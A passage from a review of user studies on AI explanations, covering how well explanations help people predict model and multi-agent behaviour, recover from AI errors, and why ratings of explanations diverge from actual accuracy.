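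Participants' comments show that an explanation helped when it stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question, and misled people when they relied on a plausible detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer. For example, one participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

Language models in the same study benefited far more than people. Averaged over all conditions, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. On the questions that people also answered, a language model's prediction matched the person's only about 60% of the time. The gains that Mayne and colleagues found may therefore overstate how much the same explanations would help a person. Hong and Roth also say their results do not show that the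 explanations are faithful, because a made-up reason can still help with prediction.

It is unclear whether a model explains itself better than an outsider could. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations produced a normalised gain 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect themselves and each other, and found no advantage for self-prediction. Any advantage seems small enough that a separate explainer could be practical if someone tests its answers.

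Looking inside the model may not show whether an explanation is correct either. Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor three tools for reading another model's internal activity, and none improved its predictions over reading the transcript alone. The tools usually detected both the feature in the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. One tool explicitly described a causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered.

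### Questions about teams of trained agents

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026; first released in 2025) tested whether people could use explanations to predict what a team of robots would do. Each robot had its own trained policy and could see only what was nearby. In such a team, two robots may finish their tasks in either order without affecting each other, so the records often leave the order uncertain.

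Their explainer marks this uncertainty with "may". If a user asks when robots 2 and 4 do task C, it might answer that task A must be complete and that task B may need to be too. It answers "why not" questions by naming the missing conditions, and "what" questions by listing the tasks that will or may come next.

In the study, 21 participants answered questions about four robots doing search and rescue. Each person used both the new explanations and an adaptation of Hayes and Shah's earlier method, which explained each robot separately and merged the results. For each method, they answered two prediction questions of each type ("when", "why not" and "what"), 12 in all. For "why not", they read why the robots had not done a task on one map and then predicted what would happen on another.

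Participants answered significantly more questions correctly with the new explanations for all three types (p ≤ 0.01). They also rated these explanations higher on all seven scales, including understanding, satisfaction and trust. The differences in accuracy were very large, but the study had no group without explanations. Part of the difference could be because the older method left out facts about teamwork that participants needed to answer the questions.

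A companion study with 20 people compared two ways of summarising a team's behaviour. The average score was 4.25 out of 6 with the new summaries and 3.1 with the others, but people rated the new summaries higher on only one of seven scales, completeness.

### Noticing when the AI is wrong

People who get advice from an AI system also need to know when to ignore it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that measured how well university students did this. The systems gave single answers rather than carrying out a series of actions, but a user who has to approve an agent's next step faces a similar choice.

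In the first study, 27 people worked on visual puzzles in which they had to identify the missing picture in a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. After they saw the AI's answer, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, while confidence barely changed (3.66 to 3.61 out of 5). The explanation made people more confident (3.81) but not more accurate (48.8%).

The second study divided 100 people into five groups. Each person solved ten puzzles, and in the four groups with AI support, the AI was wrong on four of the ten. The researchers measured error recovery, the share of the AI's mistakes for which the participant rejected its answer and chose the correct one. Recovery was 16.2% with explanations written by a language model and 37.5% when people saw the probability the AI gave to each option, but it did not differ significantly across the four AI groups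 (p = 0.055). The groups also saw different selections of puzzles, and the advice came from different models. The study therefore can't establish that language-model explanations hide mistakes. It does show that AI answers helped, since accuracy was 24.6% without them and between 53.5% and 60.5% with them.

In the third study, 80 people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, and the AI was again wrong on four out of ten. This time, the language model's explanations worked best.

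| Support | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit a verbal task better than a visual one. But the explanations also differed in content, because the researchers asked the model to comment on every option for the LSAT and to justify its choice for the puzzles. When the AI was wrong on the LSAT, its comment on the correct option may have given people a reason to reject its answer. The paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and error recovery on the LSAT, so one may be a copying error, although the percentages in the table are consistent with one another.

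Even in the best group, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes. Overall accuracy would not have shown this, so a builder should measure agreement and recovery separately.

### Why ratings cannot replace either check

Satisfaction and trust ratings are the easiest results to collect for agents of any architecture, but they cannot test faithfulness because raters do not know what happened inside the agent. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) unintentionally show this in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They compared seven kinds of explanation and a no-explanation group, using 286 people who answered questions with advice from a virtual agent. The researchers had written the explanations themselves, so there was no decision process for the explanations to match. People still gave most of them good scores for how well they conveyed the agent's reasoning.

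Ratings are also a poor guide to usefulness. In the same study, people's ratings of how explainable the agent was had a correlation of 0.56 with their trust in it, but only 0.15 with their accuracy. The type of explanation made no significant difference to people's accuracy, trust or how often they took the agent's advice. Ratings of a given format can vary between studies. Probabilities had the lowest explainability score in this study, but people in Cohen and colleagues' puzzle study found them the clearest kind of support.

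Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) compared ratings and accuracy for trained agents in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving and one for losing a life quickly. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' behaviour and asked which of the four goals each agent had. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

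| Explanation | Correct goal | Ease of identifying the goal (out of 5) | Understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Forecast of future rewards | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Heat map of what influenced the action | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

People rated the description of the next action almost as highly as the video, although their accuracy with it was close to chance. When they said they were very confident in an answer based on this description, they were right only 20.8% of the time. The reward forecast had the second-highest accuracy but the lowest ratings. Much of its accuracy came from one goal, losing a life, because only the agent with that goal had negative rewards. The training reward is also an imperfect ground truth, since it shows what an agent should have learned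 to pursue, and these agents sometimes played badly.

Ratings and performance sometimes agree, as they did for the LSAT explanations and for the "when", "why not" and "what" answers, but a builder can find this out only by measuring both. The extra trust that Winikoff's contrastive explanations produced would be harmful in a robot that kept making mistakes. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a set of automatic tests for explanations of trained agents, warns that relying too heavily on human evaluation can reward persuasiveness.

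Researchers have good reasons to keep collecting ratings. Gyevnar and Towers point out that people's feelings about an explanation may affect whether they adopt it. A faithful explanation doesn't help people who find it so tiresome that they switch it off. Comments and low ratings can also show researchers what to fix. Some participants in the Ms. Pac-Man study said the explanations or the task confused them, and Towers and colleagues would now write clearer instructions.

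Gyevnar and Towers also argue that people's beliefs about an explanation should match how well it works, and researchers can test this only by asking about those beliefs. Hong and Roth found the gap between confidence and accuracy because they recorded both for every prediction. If they had measured only accuracy, the explanations would have seemed slightly helpful, and they would have missed how much the explanations raised people's confidence.
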